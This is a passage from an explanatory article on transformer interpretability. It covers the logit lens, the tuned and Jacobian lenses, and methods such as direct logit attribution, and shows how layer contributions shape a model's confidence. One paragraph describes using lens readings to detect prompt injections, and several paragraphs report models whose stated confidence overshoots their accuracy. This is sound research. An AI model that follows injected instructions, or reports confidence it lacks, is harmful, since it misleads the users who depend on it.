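# The logit lens, and how agreement and conflict among layers shape a language model's confidence

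## How does a transformer turn many layers' outputs into one prediction?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Most large models in wide use are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96), and each layer adds a vector, a long list of numbers, to a running total. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion at an intermediate layer, before the total is complete. Because the layers' vectors are added together, they can reinforce or partly cancel one another, which affects how strongly the final prediction favours one continuation over the rest.

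Much of the vocabulary for this additive view comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanisms for current architectures.

### From text to a running total

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding matrix holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary, so a prompt of twelve tokens becomes twelve starting vectors, one per position. Each position then has its own running total, called the residual stream, which is the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

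A layer has two blocks. One of them, the attention block, carries information between positions using several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position, each head computes a weight for every position up to and including it by comparing the current position's "query" vector with each position's "key" vector. The head then takes a weighted sum of those positions' vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix, and adds the result to the current position's stream. "Attention Is All You Need", the original transformer paper, describes stacking the heads' results together and multiplying them by one big matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one piece per head gives the same output, so each head can be treated as adding its own vector to the stream.

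The feed-forward block (often called the MLP) processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a long list of activations, applies a nonlinear function to each one, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to produce a vector of the stream's length. This output is also a sum of fixed vectors, each scaled by one activation.

The vector that a layer, block or head adds to the residual stream is its contribution. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes one layer's step compactly as

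$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the stream after layer $l$, $a_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$, and $m_l$ is that of the feed-forward block. Unrolling the step over all $L$ layers gives the final vector:

$$r_L = r_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{l,h} + m_l\Big)$$

That is the embedding plus the sum of all contributions, with nothing left over.

The sum is exact, but its later terms depend on earlier ones. Layer 20 computes its contribution from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 19, so deleting an early term would change many later ones. Not every contribution carries new evidence about the next token. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons perform a kind of memory management, reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative to the stream. A vector that opposes an earlier one may therefore only be freeing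 space in the stream.

### From the final vector to probabilities

Before the last step the model rescales the final vector. This is final normalisation, and it comes in two common forms. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square instead. (Current models also normalise the input to every block, but that affects only the copy which the block takes in. The stream itself carries on unscaled.)

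Next comes the unembedding, a matrix with one column per vocabulary token. The dot product of the normalised vector with a token's column is that token's logit, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so each token's logit splits into one share per contribution. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) and the 2024 primer both give this formula without final normalisation. The split still works with normalisation included if we take the scaling factor from the finished vector and treat it as a constant. But the factor depends on all the contributions together, and this also affects confidence.

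For example, suppose a model has one layer and a vocabulary of three tokens, and the prompt is "The capital of France is". The numbers here are invented and already include the normalisation factor.

| Source | Paris | Lyon | Rome | Paris minus Lyon | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Attention block | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Feed-forward block | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
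| Logit (sum) | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +3.0 |
| Probability | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | | |

The exponentials of the three logits are 20.09, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 23.80. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the bottom row.

Top probability is the largest entry, here 0.844. Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy here is 0.76 bits. It would be 1.58 bits if the probability were split equally among three tokens, and zero if it were all on one. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026), a study of machine translation, uses token probability and vocabulary entropy as its internal measures of certainty.

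The logit margin is the difference between two tokens' logits, which is 2.0 for Paris over Lyon. It determines the ratio of their probabilities. Since $e^{2.0}$ is about 7.4, Paris's probability of 0.844 is about 7.4 times Lyon's 0.114. This works because the logarithm of a token's probability equals its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) uses the fact that the softmax total is the same for every token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's therefore cancels that term and leaves the projection of the residual stream onto the single direction that separates the two tokens.

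These measures don't always move together. If a token has probability 0.5 and a single rival has the other 0.5, the margin is zero and the entropy is 1 bit. If the other 0.5 is instead spread evenly over 1,024 tokens, the top probability is still 0.5, but the margin over each rival rises to 6.9 and the entropy to 6 bits. A claim that a model became "more confident" at some layer is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure it uses.

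Two other quantities compare two distributions, such as the predictions at two depths. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow P with a code built for Q. Swapping P and Q generally changes its value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two, so it is symmetric and at most one bit.

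### Agreement and conflict between contributions

Two contributions agree on a pair of tokens if they move that pair's logit margin in the same direction, and they conflict if they move it in opposite directions. In the toy table, the attention and feed-forward blocks agree on Paris against Rome because both raise the margin. They conflict on Paris against Lyon because attention adds 3.0 and the feed-forward block subtracts 0.5. Whether two layers agree therefore depends on which tokens are compared. Contributions can also agree against the winning token, as the embedding and the feed-forward block do when both lower Paris's margin over Lyon.

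Ferrando and colleagues (2023) traced a real margin of this kind through GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, as it chose between "has" and "have" after a subject whose main noun was "report". Their method measures how much each earlier word raises or lowers the difference between the two logits at each layer. Here it attributed the choice to "report", the word that determines the verb form. Across several sets of such sentences, its attributions matched the grammatically decisive words better than those of methods that use gradients or delete words from the input. This is decent evidence that the split reflects something about how these models choose, though the models were small and a choice between two verb forms is close to the cleanest possible test case.

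### Peaked, calibrated, correct and stated

Layer contributions determine confidence in the sense of how peaked the output distribution is. A high top probability or low entropy indicates a peaked distribution. People easily confuse this kind of confidence with three other things.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated probabilities and how often it is right. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred answers a probability of 0.8, about eighty of them are correct. A model can be calibrated without favoring any one option. If it puts 0.25 on every option of a four-way multiple-choice test and is right a quarter of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help choose an answer. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, while correctness is a property of a single answer and depends on the world.

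A model can also state its confidence in words when asked ("90%", "almost certain"). This statement is more generated text, and it is only loosely linked to the output distribution. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced the process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found a representation of confidence at the line break just after the answer, which the model uses later when it writes its rating. This representation was most open to manipulation at layers 21 to 25. It accounts for a substantial part of the stated rating that token probabilities do not explain.

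Stated confidence also seems to predict correctness less well than token probability does, at least in some settings. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions and compared the two measures by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. Calibrated token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.80, and stated confidence scored 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later stand by its answer or withdraw it. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same questions.

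However, token probabilities can also be unreliable. In the same audit, the small model Gemma-3-4B was right 15.7% of the time, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.497 for token probabilities and 0.783 for stated confidence. Earlier studies disagree about which signal is better calibrated, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can reverse depending on how calibration is measured, even when the answers stay the same.

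A model can also be sure and wrong. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a harmless preamble about needing help with a school project. Mistral-7B-Instruct had been answering "Scholastic Inc" when asked who published *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*. With the preamble, it answered "J.K. Rowling", the book's author, not its publisher, and the first token of that answer had a probability of 0.99. Resampling did not help, since the sampled answers showed practically no variation in meaning.

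This is a hallucination, a fluent answer that is false or unsupported by the given context. Studies define the term differently. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, count any answer that differs from the dataset's reference answer, a strict rule that could also include "Bloomsbury", the book's British publisher. Among errors on questions that the models could otherwise answer, they classed 9% to 43% as high-certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. They tested open models from 2024 with 7 to 27 billion parameters, so the exact range may not carry over to newer systems. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, changing with the random seed. They distinguish these from errors that a model repeats consistently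 because its training data contained them. The distinction matters for any method that relies on the shape of a distribution, because an arbitrary error should leave a visible spread over rival answers, while a consistent one may leave none.

A spread-out prediction may have nothing to do with error, because most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) illustrates this with a perplexity of 8 to 32, which is the uncertainty of a choice among that many equally likely tokens, or 3 to 5 bits. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example about the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy over these strings is 1.36 bits (the paper gives 0.94 because it uses natural logarithms). The two Paris answers mean the same thing, and combining their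 probabilities lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

The effect is large enough to matter in practice. Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, grouped them by meaning and computed the entropy over the groups. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, this measure detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy over wordings. A next-token distribution doesn't group tokens by the meaning of the answers they begin. If its top two entries are "Paris" and "It", the probabilities alone aren't enough to tell whether the model is split between two answers or between two ways of giving the same one.

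## How does the logit lens read an intermediate layer, and how far can it be trusted?

The residual stream has the same length after every layer, so the model's last two steps work on an unfinished stream just as they do on the finished one. *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-2, introduced this trick and named it the logit lens. If $r_l$ is the stream after layer $l$ (many papers write $h_l$), its reading is

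$$q_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(r_l)\big)$$

where Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the unembedding, written here with one row per vocabulary token. The computation goes as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and store the stream after each layer, at each position.
2. Apply the final normalisation to a stored vector. The learned gain and offset stay the same, but the scaling factor comes from the stored vector itself.
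3. Apply the unembedding and softmax, exactly as after the last layer.

The logit lens requires no additional training. Applying it at every layer gives a series of token distributions, from which one can read off the top token or compute the entropy or the KL divergence from the final prediction.

The final vector is $r_l$ plus everything that later layers add. As Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, the logit lens sets those additions to zero, so a reading is the prediction the model would make if every layer after $l$ added nothing. In the invented Paris example above, with the scaling factor held fixed, Paris has a probability of 0.23 after the embedding, 0.86 after the attention block and 0.84 at the end. The entropy falls from 1.55 bits to 0.73, then rises slightly to 0.76 because the feed-forward block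 adds some support for Lyon.

### What the 2020 post found in GPT-2

nostalgebraist used the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, a stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and gave it the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens in very early layers were sometimes nonsense. Then came shallow guesses with the right part of speech or register, and after them better ones, though some positions skipped a stage. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers moved to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the reading passed through "million" and ended on a comma, when the right word was "billion".

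The top token shows only part of the distribution, so the post also tracked how each layer ranked the model's final top token. By the middle layers, that token was usually already among the leading candidates, even where the candidates were not yet in their final order. The KL divergence from the final prediction also shrank fairly smoothly across layers. These observations come from a few passages, and the post gives no statistics over a larger sample.

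GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so reading the raw embedding roughly returns the input token. After a single layer, the reading looked more like the final output than the input, and the input token was almost never the top prediction again. nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change and at first concluded that the model discards its input immediately, but softened this in an addendum after a reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence isn't a distance, so it was misleading to describe the distribution as "jumping" away from the input. Measured from the input's side, the change was much smaller. The input token often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands, which is fairly high in a vocabulary of 50,000.

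In one example, GPT-2 had to copy a rare word. The text explained one meaning of "plasma" and continued "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted a second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. At the position of the first "plasma", the word stayed unusually readable. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later ones can copy them, but admitted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage didn't fit this explanation. The example shows that a reading covers only one position, so the reading at the last position can give little sign of an answer that the model holds elsewhere in the text, where an attention head can copy it.

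### Why the trick works at all

The logit lens could have failed, because a network could rotate its residual stream by an arbitrary amount at every layer and correct for the rotation in the next one. Its outputs would be exactly the same, but every intermediate reading would be gibberish.

nostalgebraist gives two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so information stays in the same directions unless the model learns to move it. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty that grows with the square of the weights. Squaring makes many small changes cheaper than one big change: a single change of size 1 costs 1, while ten changes of size 0.1 cost 0.01 each, or 0.1 altogether. The model therefore tends to spread its work over many layers and nudge the stream a little at a time.

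Belrose and colleagues found some support for this picture in Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They compared each layer's contribution with the direction that would most quickly reduce the model's prediction error. At every layer, the contribution pointed partly in that direction at least 95% of the time. The alignment was weak (a cosine similarity of at most 0.05, where 1 is perfect alignment) but far stronger than random vectors would produce. Removing any one layer except the first also barely hurt the model's predictions.

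### How a reading can mislead

Other models are harder to read than GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B in which the lens gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21, even in an extended version that keeps the model's last layer. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top token was often the input token, the opposite of what the 2020 post reported.

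They also measured the lens's bias by averaging its readings at one layer over a large amount of text and comparing the result with the average final prediction. If later layers only added evidence, they would raise a given token's probability about as often as they lowered it, so the two averages should match. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the same measure between the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters was 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, some of the apparent change from layer to layer comes from the lens's error shrinking and has nothing to do with the prompt.

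The logit lens can be inaccurate partly because later layers don't add zero on average. If they always add roughly the same vector, the model can come to depend on it, but the logit lens leaves it out. The directions that carry information also drift with depth. In Pythia 12B, two outlier dimensions with very large variance appear at layer 4 and dominate any comparison between layers. Even with those two removed, the remaining structure changes steadily, so distant layers resemble each other less than neighbouring ones do.

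This makes the entropy of an intermediate reading hard to interpret. Suppose a layer encodes a single answer, "Paris", but along a direction that scores almost equally against every row of the unembedding. The logits would be nearly equal, and with GPT-2's vocabulary the entropy would be close to its maximum of 15.6 bits. A later layer could still turn the stored answer into a near-certain prediction. A high-entropy reading can therefore mean either that the model has many candidates or that it has one the lens can't read yet.

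A low-entropy reading can also mislead. On BLOOM 560M, the lens gave very high probability to the input token at many layers and positions, but the model was not confidently predicting that the same token would come next. Both problems affect any claim about the depth at which a model settles on a prediction.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct these errors with the tuned lens. It puts the stream through an affine map, which is a matrix $A_l$ plus a constant vector $b_l$, before the final normalisation:

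$$q_l^{\text{tuned}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_l r_l + b_l)\big)$$

Each layer has its own map. The constant represents what later layers add on average, and the matrix converts the directions used at layer $l$ into those used by the unembedding.

Training does not change the language model. The map starts as the identity, so the lens initially matches the ordinary logit lens. Each step adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to reduce the KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's reading. Belrose and colleagues used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and training a full set of maps took under an hour on a machine with eight GPUs. The target is the model's own prediction rather than the true next word, so training doesn't push the map to encode facts that are missing from the model.

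Across the models tested, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, the tuned readings were much less biased than the logit lens's and predicted text better. A map trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest drop in performance. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it. This transfer suggests that the maps capture something stable about how the stream is organised.

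The advantage also appeared in a practical test on Pythia 12B, where Belrose and colleagues used the series of readings to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to take over a model. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the same method did worse on most tasks with logit-lens readings. But a simpler detector that used only the stream at the middle layer was about as good overall, so following the prediction through every layer added little here.

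A flexible map trained to match the final output can learn which early signals tend to precede which outputs, and then produce the output before the model has worked it out. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) saw this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, as described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one prompt, the model reaches the answer "red" by first identifying Mars. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the network, while "Mars" appeared at some layers but ranked lower.

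In the first third of the network, the tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens because it adds a constant vector, which is the same for every prompt. The tuned lens's matrix there was practically the identity, and without the vector its readings were almost the same as the logit lens's. An early tuned reading may therefore look sensible because it resembles typical text, yet carry little information about the prompt.

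### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed a different correction in July 2026. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. The one they use records how much each entry of the final vector would change if an entry of the stream at layer $l$ changed slightly. They build the lens in these steps:

1. Run the model on 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long, and store the streams.
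2. For a position $t$ at layer $l$, work backwards through the network to find how a small change there would alter the final vector at $t$ and at every later position $t'$.
3. Average these Jacobians over positions and sequences, which leaves a single matrix $J_l$ for each layer.
4. To read a stream, multiply it by $J_l$, then apply the final normalisation, the unembedding and softmax.

As formulas:

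$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial r_{L,t'}}{\partial r_{l,t}}\right], \qquad q_l^{\text{Jacobian}} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_l r_l)\big)$$

With $J_l$ set to the identity, this is the logit lens again. (For Sonnet 4.5 the target was actually the vector before the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier.)

A Jacobian from one prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and how the concept is used in that particular prompt. Averaging over many prompts keeps mostly the general tendency. The result is a list of words that the vector tends to make the model produce, now or later in the text, rather than a provisional guess at the next token.

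For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer contains the word "spider", but the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the stream's component along the "spider" direction with one along the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, this replacement produced the expected new answer 54% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

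One test of the lenses used prompts that require a known intermediate word, one that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and measured how highly each lens ranked that word. A second test compared each lens's output with the model's actual next-token distribution.

| Lens | Map before final normalisation | Finding the hidden intermediate word | Matching the model's next-token distribution |
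|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Second | Second at most layers |
| Tuned lens | Trained, $A_l r_l + b_l$ | Worst | Best |
| Jacobian lens | Averaged derivatives, $J_l r_l$ | Best | Worst at most layers |

The Jacobian lens was only modestly better than the logit lens on two of the six sets of prompts. None of the three lenses gave meaningful readings in the first third of the network, and their readings all agreed in the last few layers.

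Gurnee and colleagues consider the poor result in the last column desirable, since they want to see the computation rather than its outcome. For work on confidence, it is a limitation. The entropy of a Jacobian reading measures the spread over words that might come up at some point, so it is a poor guide to how uncertain the model is about the next word.

An informal replication reported that the Jacobian lens failed on GPT-2 Small and Medium. It measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own final choice on 60 new prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, with a practical tie at the remaining layer. This is consistent with Gurnee and colleagues' own finding that their lens was the worst at predicting the next token. Stronger evidence against the lens is that it also did worse at predicting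 tokens one to five places further on, which is closer to its purpose. But the replication used at most 150 sequences, compared with 1,000 in the original, on models where the logit lens works unusually well, and it didn't test for hidden intermediate words. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on another open model, which is only slight evidence in the lens's favor.

The replication is more useful for the two mistakes it revealed, the first of which concerns token frequency. GPT-2's final step gives every token a fixed bonus or penalty, whatever the prompt, which correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of how common the token is. A lens can therefore rank the right token well just by favouring common tokens such as commas and spaces. Without this adjustment, the right token's typical rank at the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992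 for the Jacobian lens.

The second mistake involved outlier dimensions. When the replication kept only the largest 1% of entries in $J_l$, the Jacobian lens scored best at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, all of them generic filler. The surviving entries came from two dimensions of GPT-2's residual stream that are known for extreme values. The lens hardly responded to the prompt, despite its good average score. Inspecting the top tokens, or comparing the lens with a baseline that ignores the prompt, would reveal this problem.

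### Testing whether the model uses what a lens reads

Even a clean reading shows only what can be decoded from a vector. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly in intermediate layers before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The reading doesn't show whether "steward" affected the answer, so it can't establish that the model suppressed a stereotype. The student was unsure what to conclude from it.

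In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also note that later layers may never use the information that any lens recovers. Gurnee and colleagues found an example when they gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages and set it different tasks. The name of the language appeared in the readings about equally often whatever the task. They then replaced the "Spanish" component with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so only the first task depended on the language shown in the readings.

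Activation patching is a common way to test this. The experimenter runs two similar prompts, copies a stored vector from the first run into the second at the same layer, and checks how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completed "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copied in the layer-20 vector from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the answer became "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that vector and "Paris" only third, so predicting the vector's effect from the top token would have given the wrong answer.

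Patching moves the whole vector, including everything in it that the lens doesn't read. A narrower test removes only the part along a single direction $v$, such as a token's direction under one of the lenses:

$$\tilde r = r - \frac{r \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v$$

If removing part of the residual stream changes the output much more than removing an unrelated direction does, the model was probably using that part. Belrose and colleagues advise replacing the removed part with its average value over a dataset. Setting it to zero can put the stream in a state that never occurs in normal use, and the resulting damage would look like evidence that the part matters. If the output doesn't change, the result is ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that the model may hold the same information elsewhere or reach the answer another way.

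A claim about confidence needs a stricter test. If a reading tracks the developing prediction, an intervention that moves the reading towards one token should move the final output the same way. In Pythia 160M, Belrose and colleagues took the ten directions that most influenced a lens's reading, replaced the stream's values along them with values from a different text, and compared the change in the reading with the change in the output. The changes matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. In Pythia 410M, they removed directions one at a time at layer 18, and the effects on the tuned lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. Both models are tiny by current standards. On large models, the closest equivalent is the exchanges of "spider" for "ant" and "Spanish" for "French", but these test only which word the model uses,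 not how strongly it favours that word.

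## How can one layer's contribution be separated from the running total?

A reading after layer 20 includes the embedding and the contributions of all twenty layers. If "Paris" ranks first, layer 20 may have put it there, or layer 12 may have done so while layer 20 added almost nothing. Researchers have three ways to isolate one layer's contribution, and these can give different results for the same layer. Direct logit attribution calculates how much of a final logit comes from that contribution. An isolated reading applies the lens to the contribution alone, as if it were the whole residual stream. *IG-Lens* (Nguyen, 2026) credits each layer with the change in a token's lens probability from the previous layer.

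### Direct logit attribution

The invented Paris table was an example of direct logit attribution, or DLA. In a real model with RMSNorm, the calculation for a contribution $c$ goes like this:

1. Run the model and store $c$, along with $\sigma(r_L)$, the root mean square of the finished stream.
2. Divide $c$ by $\sigma(r_L)$ and multiply each entry by the learned gain $\gamma$.
3. Take the dot product with $u_i$, token $i$'s row of the unembedding.

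$$\mathrm{DLA}_i(c) = \frac{(\gamma \odot c)\cdot u_i}{\sigma(r_L)}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Since the same number divides every contribution, the shares (including the embedding's) add up to the token's logit. LayerNorm also requires subtracting each contribution's own mean and listing the learned offset as a separate share. Replacing $u_i$ with $u_i - u_j$ gives shares of the margin between two tokens. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this form.

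A contribution to a single logit means little by itself, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, therefore subtract the average contribution across the vocabulary. In the Paris table, the feed-forward block adds 0.5 to Paris's logit and an average of 0.5 across the three tokens, so its corrected contribution is zero.

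In a worked example from *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), the layers' shares added up to within 0.04 logits of the exact margin of 4.31. The study also split each layer's share by features, which are learned directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. In the final layer, features for verifying and checking supplied +3.5, but others cancelled most of it, leaving a share of only +0.7. A layer's share can therefore be small even when its features make large, opposing contributions.

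Freezing the scale makes the shares add up, but a contribution's share doesn't always equal the change caused by removing it. Suppose a contribution is exactly half of the final vector. DLA gives it half of every logit, but removing it only halves the vector's length, which normalisation restores, so the logits stay the same. *READ* (2026), a study of a video model, argues that a part which only rescales the stream should get no credit.

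Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, give a formula that makes the missing piece explicit. If $w = \gamma \odot (u_i - u_j)$, then removing $c$ lowers the margin between the two tokens by

$$\frac{w\cdot c}{\sigma(r_L)} \;+\; w\cdot(r_L - c)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r_L)} - \frac{1}{\sigma(r_L - c)}\right)$$

The part before the plus sign is the DLA share. The part after it arises because removing $c$ changes the stream's length, so normalisation rescales everything else. When $c$ is half of $r_L$, the two parts cancel exactly.

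The rescaling can cause large errors in DLA. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared DLA with the actual effect of subtracting each attention head's output from GPT-2 Small's final stream. Over 1,000 sequences, the average gap was 49% of the average size of the actual effect. They also fine-tuned a version of the model to divide by a fixed number instead of a computed scale, and the gap for that version was zero.

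These figures are for the correct token's logit alone. A change of scale multiplies all the logits, so part of the change may be common to every token and cancel when one logit is subtracted from another to get a margin. Chlenski and colleagues found that the rescaling had only small effects on margins between answers in open models, though they deleted sentences from prompts rather than layers from the network. DLA is probably safer for comparing two tokens than for explaining one raw logit.

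### Isolated readings

An isolated reading puts the contribution through the complete final step:

$$q(c) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(c)\big)$$

Here the scaling factor comes from $c$ itself, whereas DLA takes it from the finished stream. The difference is easy to miss in papers because both methods can be written as the same formula. McGrath and colleagues, for example, write their measure as the lens applied to a layer's output, then specify in the text that they freeze the scale.

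Normalisation divides a vector by its own size, so doubling a contribution or shrinking it a hundredfold doesn't change its isolated reading. Real models add a tiny constant to the denominator, but this matters only for vectors close to zero. The invented numbers below compare two contributions that point in the same direction, where the final stream has a root mean square of 20.

| | Large contribution | Tiny contribution |
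|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 10 | 0.1 |
| Dot product with the Paris-minus-Lyon direction | 40 | 0.4 |
| DLA share of the margin | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Effect on the ratio of Paris to Lyon, by DLA | × 7.4 | × 1.02 |
| Margin in the isolated reading | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ratio of Paris to Lyon in the isolated reading | 54.6 | 54.6 |

The tiny contribution barely affects the output, but read in isolation it gives the same margin as the large one does. In a model with RMSNorm, the isolated margin equals the DLA share times $\sigma(r_L)/\sigma(c)$. This factor is 2 for the large contribution and 200 for the tiny one. Because the factor differs between contributions, isolated logits do not add up to the model's logits.

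An isolated reading can still show which tokens a layer's output favours. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *TriLens*, use the entropy of such readings to detect hallucinations, but warn that an isolated reading is not a next-token prediction. They read attention and feed-forward blocks separately because a reading of the whole stream can hide a conflict when the two blocks cancel. However, the isolated readings alone don't show whether the blocks cancel or one outweighs the other. For the same reason, low entropy shows that a contribution favours few tokens but doesn't establish that the layer made the model confident.

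### IG-Lens

People usually ask about a token's probability rather than its logit, and Nguyen set out to divide that probability among layers exactly. The method borrows from integrated gradients, a technique that explains a change in a function's output by adding up its gradient along a path. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the logit lens gives the target token when it reads the vector $h$. The share of layer $l$ is the integral along a straight line from the previous layer's stream to its own:

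$$\mathrm{IG}_l = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(r_{l-1} + a(r_l - r_{l-1})\big)\cdot(r_l - r_{l-1})\,da = f(r_l) - f(r_{l-1})$$

The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that the gradient added up along a path equals the difference between the function's values at its ends. When we add the layers together, each intermediate value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the ends remain:

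$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{IG}_l = f(r_L) - f(r_0)$$

In practice, Nguyen replaces the embedding $r_0$ with a baseline vector averaged over the sequence, so the sum is the rise in probability from that baseline.

Each layer's share is therefore the difference between successive logit-lens probabilities, so it can be calculated from the ordinary readings without an integral. Nguyen's default implementation doesn't calculate any gradients. The shares add up exactly even if the lens is poor, so an exact sum isn't evidence that they are meaningful. If layer 8 computes an answer but stores it in a direction that the lens can't read until layer 14 rotates it, the method attributes the answer to layer 14.

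Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The prompt is "What is the capital of Vietnam?" and the answer is "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." Here are the shares for three of the answer's tokens. The final-layer values for "capital" and "is" are calculated by subtraction from the totals.

| Token | Up to layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Total |
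|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
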